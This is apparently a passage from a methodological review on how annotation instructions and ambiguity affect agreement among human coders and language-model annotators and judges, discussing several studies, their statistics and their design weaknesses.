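Agreement, measured by alpha, is half as high as under the minimal instructions, but the share of correct labels is four times as high. An experimenter who looked only at alpha would have concluded that the minimal instructions were better.

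The annotators' comments show why many did not follow the rules. Some found it hard to judge which of two feelings was stronger. Others preferred their own view. The instructions gave "England lost to France" as an example of a negative sentence, but one annotator marked similar sentences neutral, explaining, "I really don't care about football, England, or France". In the detailed group, 36% agreed that the instructions went against their intuition, and the number who said they rarely checked the instructions was about the same as the number who said they checked them often. The detailed instructions did seem to help with sarcasm, which 58% of the minimal group found challenging, compared with 36% of the detailed group.

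In Webson and colleagues' experiment, people mostly followed a one-line instruction that went against their default. In this study, about half went back to their default when the instructions were long and the rule took effort to apply. The two versions of the instructions differed in length, examples and rules, so the study can't show which of these mattered. A short set of rules with more practice might have worked better.

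### Examples that annotators copy

Annotators also write material for datasets, such as questions about a passage. The examples in their instructions act much like in-context examples in a prompt, since annotators infer from them what kind of question the requester wants. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the most common word pattern in the instruction examples of 14 language datasets, then for the same pattern in what annotators wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the items annotators wrote.

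In one dataset on the duration of events, all three examples shown to annotators began with "How long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the test set. Annotators could have asked "For how much time" or "What is the duration of" instead. In another dataset, "What is the name" and its variants made up 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the questions.

This comparison is only indirect evidence that the instructions had an effect. Some of the patterns, such as "what" followed by "is" or "did", are so common in English that annotators would have used them often without any prompting. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that they had no collection of natural questions to compare with. They have better evidence from two of the datasets, for which they compared questions written with and without examples in the instructions. The dominant pattern was much less frequent without examples.

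Copied patterns can also make models look better than they are. The researchers trained language models of the time on seven of the datasets and scored them separately on questions with and without the copied patterns. Smaller models scored 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. The gap for larger models was 1.4 points. Because annotators treated a few examples as the definition of the task, a dataset meant to test reasoning about time may partly test how well models answer "How long" questions.

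### Why it is hard to find the cause of disagreement

When two annotators disagree, the instructions may have two readings, the item may be ambiguous, the annotators may hold different views, or one of them may have been careless. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, argue that researchers too readily blame annotators for problems that began with the task design. They imagine a team that asks for answers representing "a good output from a chatbot" without further explanation. An annotator who uses ChatGPT appears to be cheating, but may believe this is how to find good chatbot outputs.

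Pradhan and colleagues asked workers for pictures of ambiguous examples of a dog, and one worker sent a photograph of a man. The researchers took it for spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

Asking the same person twice can help to separate carelessness from stable differences between people. Suppose each annotator has a settled answer to a yes-or-no item but gives the other answer by mistake with probability $e$. The probability that an annotator gives the same label on two occasions is

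$$(1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

which is 0.82 if $e$ is 0.1. If all the annotators have the same settled answer, two different people also agree with probability 0.82. If their settled answers are evenly split, two people agree only half of the time. Agreement between people therefore falls below agreement within a person only when people differ in some lasting way.

Abercrombie and colleagues turn this idea into a matrix for interpreting labels.

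| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **They repeat their own labels** | Different opinions | Straightforward item, good data |
| **They change their own labels** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or values that have changed over time |

In their experiment, annotators changed their own labels about three quarters as often as they disagreed with each other, so inconsistency alone could explain most of the disagreement on those contentious items. A few careless people can't account for the inconsistency, since even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their labels. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

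Their hand-sorting of the items did not support the matrix, which also has no category for unclear instructions. In the invented example at the start, Ana and Bo followed the animal rule while Cem and Dee followed the outdoor rule. If all four labelled the sentences again two weeks later, they would probably repeat their labels, and under the matrix their disagreement would count as a difference of opinion.

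A misreading that everyone shares is even harder to detect. On AmbiSent's sentences about two different things, the annotators with minimal instructions repeated their own labels 88.9% of the time and had an alpha above 0.60, so these sentences would fall towards the "straightforward" corner of the matrix. But the majority label matched the intended one for only half of the sentences.

### Designs that isolate the instructions

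Of the studies here, the AmbiSent experiment best isolated the effect of instructions, because it used random assignment and identical sentences, so little besides the instructions differed between the groups. Its intended labels also allowed accuracy to be measured separately from agreement. The image tasks also used the same items in each condition, but had only nine workers per condition. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, workers could decline the task after seeing their version, so the groups that completed it may have differed in more than their instructions. Nakamura and colleagues varied the instructions in another way, by revising an unclear codebook while keeping the task the same.

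To find out whether instructions affect all annotators alike, an experimenter has to vary the annotators as well as the instructions. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had annotators from four demographic backgrounds mark arguments in the same documents under four guidelines. If the gap between two groups' annotations changes with the guidelines, the annotators' views alone can't explain their disagreement.

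## One codebook given to human coders and language models

If unclear instructions cause disagreement, very different annotators given the same instructions should disagree about the same texts, and clearer instructions should help all of them. Nakamura and colleagues tested both predictions on people and language models.

### Fourteen tasks with short codebooks

The paper used one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, along with 100 texts drawn at random from each study's collection. The questions included whether a campaign message attacks the opponent and whether a speech at the United Nations presents climate change as a security threat. Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 (Mistral 7B) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5), labelled all 1,400 texts. The paper's three authors, PhD students with training in political science, labelled the same texts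 by hand, and 165 online workers each labelled 20 texts for a single question.

Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so the team had GPT-5.5 draft new ones from the descriptions in the articles, then checked and corrected the drafts. Most of the codebooks are very short, with a definition and a rule of about ten words each for "yes", "no" and tricky cases, followed by some keywords and a summary of the study.

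In the climate codebook, a text counts as "yes" if it describes climate change in terms of security, conflict or instability, or as a matter for the Security Council. The entry for tricky cases reads "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction", with no indication of whether such texts count. Several of the other codebooks also include a borderline case with no instruction on how to code it, and a coder can't resolve this kind of ambiguity by reading more carefully.

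Coders in this field normally train together, practise on a few texts and talk through their disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues had their coders do none of this. If the coders had discussed difficult cases, they would have developed shared rules that were not in the codebook or available to the models, and these rules would have raised agreement among people. However, the human figures probably understate what a trained team would achieve, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge.

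Even with discussion banned, the human coders and the models did not have exactly the same information. The authors had read the original articles to write the codebooks, so they knew more about the concepts than the models could learn from a summary. But the wording may have been easier for the models to follow because another model had helped draft the rules.

### Agreement between people and models

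Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks into two groups of seven, according to whether alpha among the three coders was above or below 0.4. The table gives the average alpha in each group.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coders with each other | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with coders (all except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models agreed less with people on tasks where people agreed less with each other. Nakamura and colleagues call people and recent models "observationally equivalent", meaning that a recent model agrees with the coders about as much as another coder does. Agreement varied much more between tasks than between people and recent models. The coders almost always agreed about attacks on opponents (alpha 0.87), but their agreement about emotive language in parliamentary speeches was no better than chance (−0.02).

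On the less reliable tasks, the models agreed with the coders at least as well as the coders agreed with each other. Greater consistency could produce this result even if the models understood the tasks no better than the coders did. Suppose that there are two possible labels and each coder independently chooses the usual one 80% of the time. Two coders then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, while a model that always chooses the usual label agrees with each coder 80% of the time. Majority votes support this explanation. Comparing the models with the coders' majority label raised alpha by 0.08 on average, and comparing the coders with the models' majority label raised it by 0.07.

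The grouping of tasks also makes the models look better here than they should. With only 100 texts per task, each alpha depends partly on chance, and a task on which the coders happened to agree less than usual is more likely to end up in the less reliable group. So the human figure of 0.28 is probably a little too low, and the 0.61 a little too high.

A model could also agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still lean towards "yes" on every unclear text. This systematic bias would distort any estimate based on its labels, so these agreement figures alone do not show that a model can replace a human annotator.

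The short codebooks could have lowered agreement among the human coders, so Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise with three studies that had detailed codebooks. In one, the three coders sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, and their alpha was still only 0.51. Alpha was 0.45 among the six experts who had originally labelled the sentences, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those experts at about 0.44. For nostalgia in manifestos, alpha was 0.55 among the coders and 0.56 among the original annotators, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the original annotators at 0.54.

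The remaining study sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, well above the human coders' 0.46. A long codebook with many exceptions may be easier for a model to keep in mind than for a person who has just read it. The models may also have seen some of this public dataset in training.

The online workers did worse than either group. On the 20 texts they labelled for each task, their average alpha with the coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. The models agreed with the coders more than the workers did on 11 of the 14 tasks. Half of these texts were chosen because models disagreed about them, so both averages are lower than they would be on ordinary texts.

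Nakamura and colleagues found that a worker's education, political knowledge and time spent did not reliably predict agreement with the coders once they accounted for the task. They take this as a sign that label quality depends more on the text and the rule than on the person. But their data suggest that the person still matters. For two of the tasks, they compared agreement on the ten texts that divided the models least. The coders agreed with each other 93% of the time on these easy texts, but the workers only 60%. Everyone had the same codebook, so the gap must come from differences in attention, training or background.

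### Texts that divide people also divide models

The three coders were unanimous on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts. Nakamura and colleagues calculated the Gini impurity of the 13 models' labels for each text, then compared the texts where the coders agreed with those where they disagreed.

| Average Gini impurity among models | Coders unanimous | Coders split |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable tasks | 0.075 | 0.250 |
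| Less reliable tasks | 0.085 | 0.239 |

If one of the 13 models dissents, the impurity is 0.14, and if two dissent, it is 0.26. So the models were close to unanimous when the human coders were, and their average impurity on texts that split the coders was about what two dissenting models would produce.

Nakamura and colleagues also left out one coder at a time and compared the models with that coder. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the left-out coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% of the time when they disagreed. There were only two possible labels, so the left-out coder always broke the tie when the other two disagreed. The 66% is therefore how often the models sided with the human majority on a divided text, compared with 50% for guessing.

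The online workers showed the same pattern, but it was weaker. Their impurity averaged 0.27 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.37 where the coders disagreed.

This is good evidence that people and models have trouble with the same texts, but ambiguity may not be the cause. A text that is long or requires specialist knowledge could cause disagreement within both groups even if the codebook had only one reading. Nakamura and colleagues looked for such causes among six features of the texts, including rare words, negation and hedging. Only length predicted disagreement among the coders, and none of the features clearly predicted disagreement among the models.

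Five political scientists who specialise in two of the topics, climate security and the World Bank's fiscal conditions for loans, also coded texts. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts that divided the models least, but only 60% of the time on those that divided them most. The three coders had the same agreement rates. If a lack of specialist knowledge were the main problem, the experts should have agreed more often than the coders on the divisive texts. The comparison covers only 40 texts, but it suggests that the main problem is unclear category boundaries. For instance, coders looking for emotive language had to decide whether a minister's routine praise for a colleague counts.

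If models disagree about the texts that people find unclear, researchers can use the models to find these texts cheaply. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports a similar result for 825 utterances that experts had labelled. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them independently, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell as the three disagreed more. Instructing models to imitate particular experts produced little variation, but models from different developers disagreed much more than models from the same developer. Nakamura and colleagues' 13 models therefore probably provide fewer than 13 independent sets of labels, since three belong to OpenAI's GPT-5 family and three to Anthropic's Claude family.

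Running one model several times is a less dependable substitute, because a model can give the same answer every time to a question that has two reasonable answers. Nakamura and colleagues had seven models label every text ten times with some randomness in their answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that split the coders and 11% of the others. But four of the seven models, including both versions of Google's Gemma 3, showed no clear difference between the two groups of texts.

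### Revising one codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the codebook was causing the disagreement by revising it for one task. The task was to decide whether each text, a piece of advice to American leaders during a Cold War crisis, was mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters. One author wrote a more detailed codebook, and the same three coders and 13 models used it to label the same 100 texts again.

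Alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, with several reaching 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, which suggests that a longer codebook can be harder for small models to apply.

It isn't clear what made the difference. Nakamura and colleagues say the revised codebook has clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But in their appendix, both versions have the same definition, rules and note on mixed cases. The revised codebook adds four example texts, two for each label. One example, about the dictator Rafael Trujillo's hold on the Dominican Republic, is labelled political although it discusses the army's loyalty at some length.

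The codebook printed as the "original" may already contain some of the revisions, since its rules are much longer than those in the other 13 codebooks. If it doesn't, the improvement came from labelled examples, not better rules. That would fit the image-labelling experiment in which examples of unclear cases helped paid workers, but it would support advising codebook writers to add labelled examples rather than rewrite their rules.

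The coders' improvement is also weak evidence that the new codebook helped. The coders had seen the texts before, they knew what the study was meant to show, and one of them had written the new codebook. No group labelled the texts a second time with the old codebook, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The experiment covered only one task, which was among the least reliable of the 14 and so had a lot of room for improvement.

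The models had no memory of the texts, but their results do not settle the matter either. Nakamura and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the coders, and the coders' labels had changed too. Suppose a model and a coder each give the intended label 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree 68% of the time. If the coder improves to 90% and the model stays the same, they agree with probability

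$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

Agreement rises even though the model has not changed. More consistent human labels should have helped the two small models, so their decline is more convincing than the improvement of the larger ones.

### What the crowd workers add

The online workers provide a better test. Nakamura and colleagues assigned them to tasks at random. Ten workers labelled 20 of the Cold War texts with the original codebook, and 12 others labelled the same texts with the revised one. None had seen the texts before or had a stake in the result.

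| | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Gini impurity among workers | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Alpha among workers | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with the coders | 60% | 66% |

The drop in impurity is statistically significant, which makes it much more plausible that the revised codebook caused people to agree more. But the significance test treats the 20 texts as the sample, so it suggests that the result would probably hold for other texts but gives little evidence that it would hold for other workers. The groups are so small that two or three careless people in one of them could make a noticeable difference.

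The increase in agreement with the coders could be due to chance. So the revised codebook made the workers agree more with each other, but it is uncertain whether it brought their labels closer to the intended task. In the AmbiSent experiment, by contrast, longer instructions made labels more accurate but reduced agreement.

The coders now agreed with each other fairly well under the revised codebook, and they agreed with the original study's expert labels about as often. This is some evidence that they did not just settle on a shared misreading.

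A clear codebook can still contain the wrong definition. Caltech describes a test in which models labelled fewer texts as toxic under a narrower definition and more under a broader one, even when the definition did not suit the task. The models were about as confident with unsuitable definitions as with suitable ones. Models that follow a bad definition this closely would tend to agree with each other, so a researcher who looked only for disagreement would miss the problem.

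### Estimates when some texts have no settled label

Some texts stay ambiguous even with a good codebook. Researchers usually choose one label for such texts, for instance by majority vote, and calculate a result as if every label were certain. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds.

Suppose that a collection has $N$ texts, of which $P$ are clearly "yes" and $A$ are ambiguous. The share $\theta$ of "yes" texts then lies in the range

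$$\frac{P}{N} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{P + A}{N}.$$

The lower end of the range counts every ambiguous text as "no", and the upper end counts them all as "yes". If 100 texts include 30 clear positives, 50 clear negatives and 20 ambiguous texts, the share of positives is between 30% and 50%. Two teams that agree about every clear text would report 30% and 50% if one counts the ambiguous texts as "no" and the other counts them as "yes".

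This simple version assumes that the labels of clear texts are correct, and it requires someone to decide which texts are ambiguous. Calling a clear text ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous text can make it too narrow, which is worse. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend counting a text as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative label can't be ruled out.

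Nobody can check every text in a large collection this way, so researchers combine the models' disagreement with a small human review. Suppose the models disagree enough to flag 14% of 10,000 texts as ambiguous. People then review a random sample of 200 texts and find that 12% are ambiguous, while the models had flagged 15% of the same sample. The models flagged three percentage points too many in the sample, so subtracting three points from 14% gives a corrected estimate of 11% for the whole collection, with an uncertainty range 11 points wide. The correction works on average even if the models judge ambiguity poorly, because the reviewed texts are chosen at random.

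Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to 4,525 passages about climate change from speeches at the United Nations. In the original study, Arias had found that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other countries to present climate change as a security issue, and that small island states were less likely. Nakamura's team wrote a more detailed codebook and reviewed 200 passages at random, but still considered 24 of them ambiguous. When they repeated the statistical analysis, different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Two standard methods, which assume that each text has one right label, gave far more precise estimates.

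The range is probably wider than it needs to be when the ambiguity comes from the codebook. To find the most extreme result, the method sets the label of each ambiguous passage separately. It can count a threat to human survival as a security issue when one country mentions it but not when another does, which no single reading of the codebook would do.

In the example with 100 texts, suppose that 12 of the 20 ambiguous texts depend on whether a threat to survival is enough for a positive label, and the other eight on whether mentioning climate change and war in the same list is enough. Two decisions then settle all 20 texts, so the share of positives can only be 0.30, 0.38, 0.42 or 0.50. Recalculating the result under each reading would show how much depends on each decision and help the researcher see which rule to clarify, which the range alone does not show.

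### Dividing a model's errors between the task and the model

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate human test to estimate how many of a model's labeling errors a better model could avoid. New annotators label some of the same items with the same codebook as the model, and the method uses their errors to measure how ambiguous the task is.

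Xu and colleagues use tasks whose labels form a scale. They separate boundary errors, which are one level away from the reference label, from conceptual errors, which are at least two levels away. If people make a given type of error at rate $h$ and the model makes it at rate $m$, the task-driven part of the model's error is

$$T = \frac{h}{h+m} \times m.$$

The remainder, $m - T$, counts as specific to the model.

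They tested the method on four sets of educational data:

- **Bloom:** sort learning objectives into six levels of thinking.
- **MathDial:** sort a tutor's moves in a conversation into four levels.
- **Uptake:** rate on three levels how far a teacher builds on what a student said.
- **GUG:** rate how grammatical a learner's sentence is, on four levels.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 labelled 150 items from each set. Two graduate students in education labelled 40 items per set, after a tutorial on the tasks. They had no time limit and worked in short rounds to avoid adding errors from fatigue. Alpha between the students ranged from 0.60 on GUG to 0.87 on Bloom.

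GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the estimated task-driven error changed by less than one percentage point on each. Better prompts also mainly reduced the model-specific error. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the method, since a better model or prompt should not make a task less ambiguous.

The formula itself produces much of this pattern, as a few invented cases show.

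| Human error | Model error | Items both get wrong | Task-driven error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | any number | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | all of them | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | none of them | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | any number | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | any number | 0.075 |

The formula for the task-driven part of the model's error uses only the overall error rates and ignores which items were wrong. With a human error of 0.20 and a model error of 0.30, it gives $0.20/0.50 \times 0.30 = 0.12$. If both rates are 0.20, it gives 0.10, whether people and the model fail on exactly the same items or have no mistakes in common. When they fail on the same items, one would expect a measure of shared ambiguity to attribute most of the model's error to the task, rather than half.

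As long as a model makes at least as many errors as people do, the formula therefore attributes at most half of the model's error to the task. Within that range, at least three quarters of any improvement counts as a reduction in model-specific error, whatever the real cause, so the task-driven part stays fairly stable. In the last two rows, the model's error falls by ten points, but the task-driven part falls by only half a point. The stability across GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 is thus weak evidence that the method separates the two causes correctly.

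Comparing errors item by item would be more informative, and it is possible because the students and models labeled the same items. If people and a model each get 20 of 100 items wrong for unrelated reasons, they should have about four errors in common. If they share 15, something about those items probably misleads both. But the cause could be difficulty or a wrong reference label instead of ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of texts that divided people with texts that divided models has the same limitation, but it uses information about individual texts.

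The human error rates are also imprecise. Xu and colleagues report their main results from 20 items per task, though they found similar patterns with 30 and 40. With 20 items, one more mistake raises a student's error rate by five percentage points. After the labelling, the students ranked the tasks by how clear the categories felt, and they had made more of the corresponding errors on the tasks they found less clear. This suggests that the distinction between boundary and conceptual errors is meaningful, but it doesn't test how the formula divides errors between task and model.

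Task-driven errors can still be reduced. The students matched the reference labels least often on Uptake, and most of their errors there were boundary errors. Uptake was also the task where the model improved substantially when Xu and colleagues used 200 additional labelled examples to optimise the prompt. This is likely because the codebook had left the boundary between neighbouring levels unclear, and the examples showed where the original annotators had drawn it.

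### A task on which neither people nor models were reliable

Agreement between people and models is of little use if both are unreliable. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied how speakers express opinions and feelings in TED talks. Annotators decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling (affect), assessed a person's behaviour (judgement) or assessed a thing (appreciation). More than one category could apply.

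Twenty-four linguistics students labelled 22 talks after a semester of training. Two students labelled each talk, and a senior researcher labelled 440 sentences from the talks as a reference. Three open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral then did the same task. The table gives alpha, averaged over 11 subject areas.

| | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
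| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and researcher together | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen with researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama with researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral with researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the human nor the machine labels are reliable enough to train other classifiers. They also note that the models' labels were closer to the researcher's than the students' labels were in all three categories.

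That comparison favours the models. Imamovic and colleagues wrote three prompts and kept the one that best reproduced the researcher's labels on a separate set of sentences, but the students were not calibrated to the researcher's views in this way. The combined figure for students and researcher also includes disagreement between the two students, while the figures for a single model include no such disagreement. The students were also not native speakers of English, though several had a very good command of it.

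The instructions also differed. The models were instructed to choose the more conservative option if unsure whether a sentence was evaluative, while the students could mark the sentence as uncertain. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the annotator than it would be if everyone had the same codebook.

The study by Imamovic and colleagues does show how a gap in the guidelines led to disagreement. Students had to judge the overall meaning of a sentence, but the guidelines did not specify whether to focus on its explicit or implied meaning. For "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do", one student chose judgement and the other appreciation. Imamovic and colleagues read the sentence as an implied criticism of a person, but a student who looked only at the explicit wording could reasonably have thought that it assessed an event. The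 researchers recommend stating in the guidelines which kind of meaning counts and having annotators mark the words on which they based each label.

The models erred more systematically. They often labelled judgement and appreciation as affect, and found only 16% to 22% of the sentences that the researcher had labelled as judgement. Three models with the same tendency will often agree on a wrong label, and checking for disagreement between them would then miss the error.

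Imamovic and colleagues also let people and models mark a sentence as ambiguous when they could not tell which category applied. The model and the researcher did not mark any of the same sentences. Nakamura and colleagues had more success with an indirect approach. They had each model give its best answer and treated a text as ambiguous if the answers differed.

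## Rating tasks in which more than one answer is reasonable

Most coders in the codebook studies had to answer yes or no even when the codebook allowed either. The same restriction affects how developers test judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs for qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness. Developers use judges because having people rate every output would be slow and expensive. To choose a judge, a team usually has several people rate a sample of outputs, treats the majority rating for each output as correct, and picks the model that matches these ratings most often.

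This test assumes that every output has one correct rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that the test can select the wrong judge because many outputs have more than one reasonable rating. A joke at a friend's expense, for example, might be rude or affectionate. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, gives two reasons why an output can have several reasonable ratings. The input may be ambiguous, as the joke is when the instruction gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant. The rating criterion may also be unclear, because the instruction uses a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

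### Forced choice and response sets

In a forced choice, a rater must pick exactly one answer. A response set contains all the answers a rater considers reasonable. Guerdan's team tested models in both formats, using one prompt that asked for the "ONE option that best applies" and another that asked for "ALL options that could reasonably apply".

Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task fully specified if every possible response set contains a single answer, and underspecified otherwise. Whether a task is underspecified therefore depends on the available answers as well as the wording of the question. A yes-or-no question about jokes is underspecified if some jokes could reasonably get either answer. Adding a "Maybe" option makes the task fully specified if the instructions reserve that option for exactly those jokes.

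To see how forced choices can mislead, suppose a company asks "Is this reply respectful?" about a set of jokes, and every human rater finds both Yes and No reasonable for every joke. Judge A also finds both reasonable. When they have to pick one, people say Yes 80% of the time and judge A says Yes 20% of the time. If their picks are independent, a person and judge A agree with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32,$$

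although their judgements are identical. Judge B finds only Yes reasonable, so it always picks Yes.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it finds reasonable | Yes and No | Yes |
| Agreement with one person's pick | 32% | 80% |
| Agreement with the majority of a large panel | 20% | 100% |
| Krippendorff's alpha with one person | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Same response set as people | 100% | 0% |

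Judge B wins every comparison based on forced choices. Using the majority answer makes the error worse, because most members of a large panel will answer Yes for almost every joke. Correcting for chance doesn't change the judges' order either.

The choice of judge matters if the company wants to withhold any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call disrespectful. By that standard, it should withhold all of these jokes. It would do so if it used judge A's response sets, but it would publish them all if it used judge B's.

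### From reasonable answers to a forced pick

Guerdan's team describe how a rater chooses one answer when several are reasonable. Each rater has a stable response set, the answers they would consistently accept if they were careful. Raters sometimes make mistakes, so the set they report may leave out a reasonable answer or include an unreasonable one. In a forced-choice task, they then pick one answer from that set.

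For an item $i$, let $\theta_i^*$ list the share of raters who have each stable response set. The matrix $E_i$ contains the probability that a rater with a given stable set ends up with each possible set after error, and $F_i$ contains the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer. The decomposition theorem gives the distribution of forced picks as

$$O_i = F_i E_i \theta_i^*.$$

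The proof adds up the probabilities of all the ways a rater could arrive at each answer. It assumes that two raters with the same stable set have the same chance of making any given error, and that two raters with the same set after error have the same chance of picking any given answer from it. Real raters may not be so uniform, as Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who often receives abuse online, for example, might be more likely than other people to pick "toxic" in a borderline case.

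Suppose 30% of raters find only Yes reasonable for some reply, 30% find only No reasonable, and 40% find both reasonable. A quarter of those in the last group overlook No by mistake. After error, 40% have only Yes, 30% have only No and 30% have both. If raters with both answers pick Yes 20% of the time, the forced picks are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.46 \\ 0.54 \end{pmatrix}.$$

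So 46% pick Yes and 54% pick No, although 70% of careful raters would accept Yes and 70% would accept No.

The forced picks would be the same if 46% of raters found only Yes reasonable, 54% found only No reasonable and nobody made mistakes. Adding more raters would not reveal which case is true. A second theorem shows that, even if raters never make mistakes, the response sets can be recovered from forced picks only when the task is fully specified. With two answers and three possible response sets, the picks provide one independent number, but describing the response sets takes two.

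Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the shares of raters who accept each answer. If $\Omega^H_k$ is the share of people whose response set includes answer $k$, and $\Omega^J_k$ is the share of the judge's repeated ratings that include it, the difference on one item is

$$\sum_k \left(\Omega^J_k - \Omega^H_k\right)^2.$$

The average of this over all items is the mean squared error. It is 0 for judge A, which accepts both answers as people do, and 1 for judge B, which never accepts No.

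### Tests with nine judges

Guerdan's team built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets. The tasks included rating the toxicity of online comments, deciding whether one text follows from another, and judging whether summaries were fluent, relevant and factually consistent. The team used nine commercial models as judges, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Newer models have since replaced them all. The team ran each judge ten times on each item with each prompt format.

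They then compared how well different measures of agreement with people identified the best judge for two practical uses. One was content filtering, where a good judge allows and suppresses the same outputs that people would. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a model's outputs that are toxic. In both cases, an output counted as toxic when the share of its ratings that included "toxic" passed a threshold, and they tried a range of thresholds.

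Judges selected through forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected through response sets. In an example from Guerdan's guide to the study's software, the standard method ranked the best judge, o3-mini, fourth.

The harm varied by task. For one of the tasks about whether one text follows from another, the judge that scored best on a standard agreement measure was also the best at estimating how often the answer was positive. For the fluency of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a measure based on forced-choice ratings. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

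The models also differed in how they chose a single answer. When a judge picked "not fluent" in the forced choice, the probability that its response set included "fluent" ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Measuring this difference requires only the models' answers, with no assumptions about people. Because the models differ this much, they can't all match the way people choose.

### How much depends on simulated response sets

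The existing datasets contained only forced picks from human raters, so the researchers had to simulate the raters' response sets. They assumed that some fraction $\beta$ of the people who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for a range of $\beta$ values based on the models' behaviour.

Suppose 30 of 100 people call a comment toxic and 70 call it not toxic. If $\beta$ is 0, then 30% of people consider "toxic" reasonable. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the share is

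$$0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.51.$$

Although the human data are the same in both cases, a filter that suppresses comments when at least half of people could reasonably call them toxic would allow this comment in the first case and suppress it in the second.

The case for response sets is therefore strongest when $\beta$ is large. Measures that compare only the most common pick, such as alpha after a majority vote, led to poor choices of judge even when $\beta$ was small. But the best measure using the full distribution of forced picks was almost as good as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. To know whether response sets are worth collecting for a task, a team would need to find out how often people who answer "not toxic" would also accept "toxic".

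The simulation also gave the recommended measure an advantage, because the measure's main form used the same $\beta$ that had generated the human response sets. A more realistic version, which estimated $\beta$ from about 100 simulated ratings in both formats, did almost as well. But estimation was easy because each task had a single $\beta$ for all of its items. If 50 of the 100 raters picked the negative answer and $\beta$ is 0.3, the standard error of the estimate is only about 6.5 percentage points. Real values probably differ between items, since someone who calls a sarcastic comment "not toxic" is more likely to have had doubts than someone who says the same of a weather report.

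The appendix's conversion tables put the people represented by $\beta$ in the group that finds only the positive answer reasonable, although these people picked the negative one. This could also affect the results. It doesn't change the share of people who accept the positive answer, which is the only share the two practical uses depend on. But it lowers the share who accept the negative answer, and the mean squared error uses both shares. The mistake may be in the tables rather than in the analysis.

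Some of the errors from forced choices, including the one about fluent summaries, occurred even when $\beta$ was 0. In that condition, people's forced picks and response sets are the same by assumption, but the judges' differ. The researchers selected judges using their forced picks but measured their performance using their response sets. Part of the problem is therefore that a judge can behave differently when it answers a different question. A team could avoid this by testing a judge with the same prompt format it will use afterwards.

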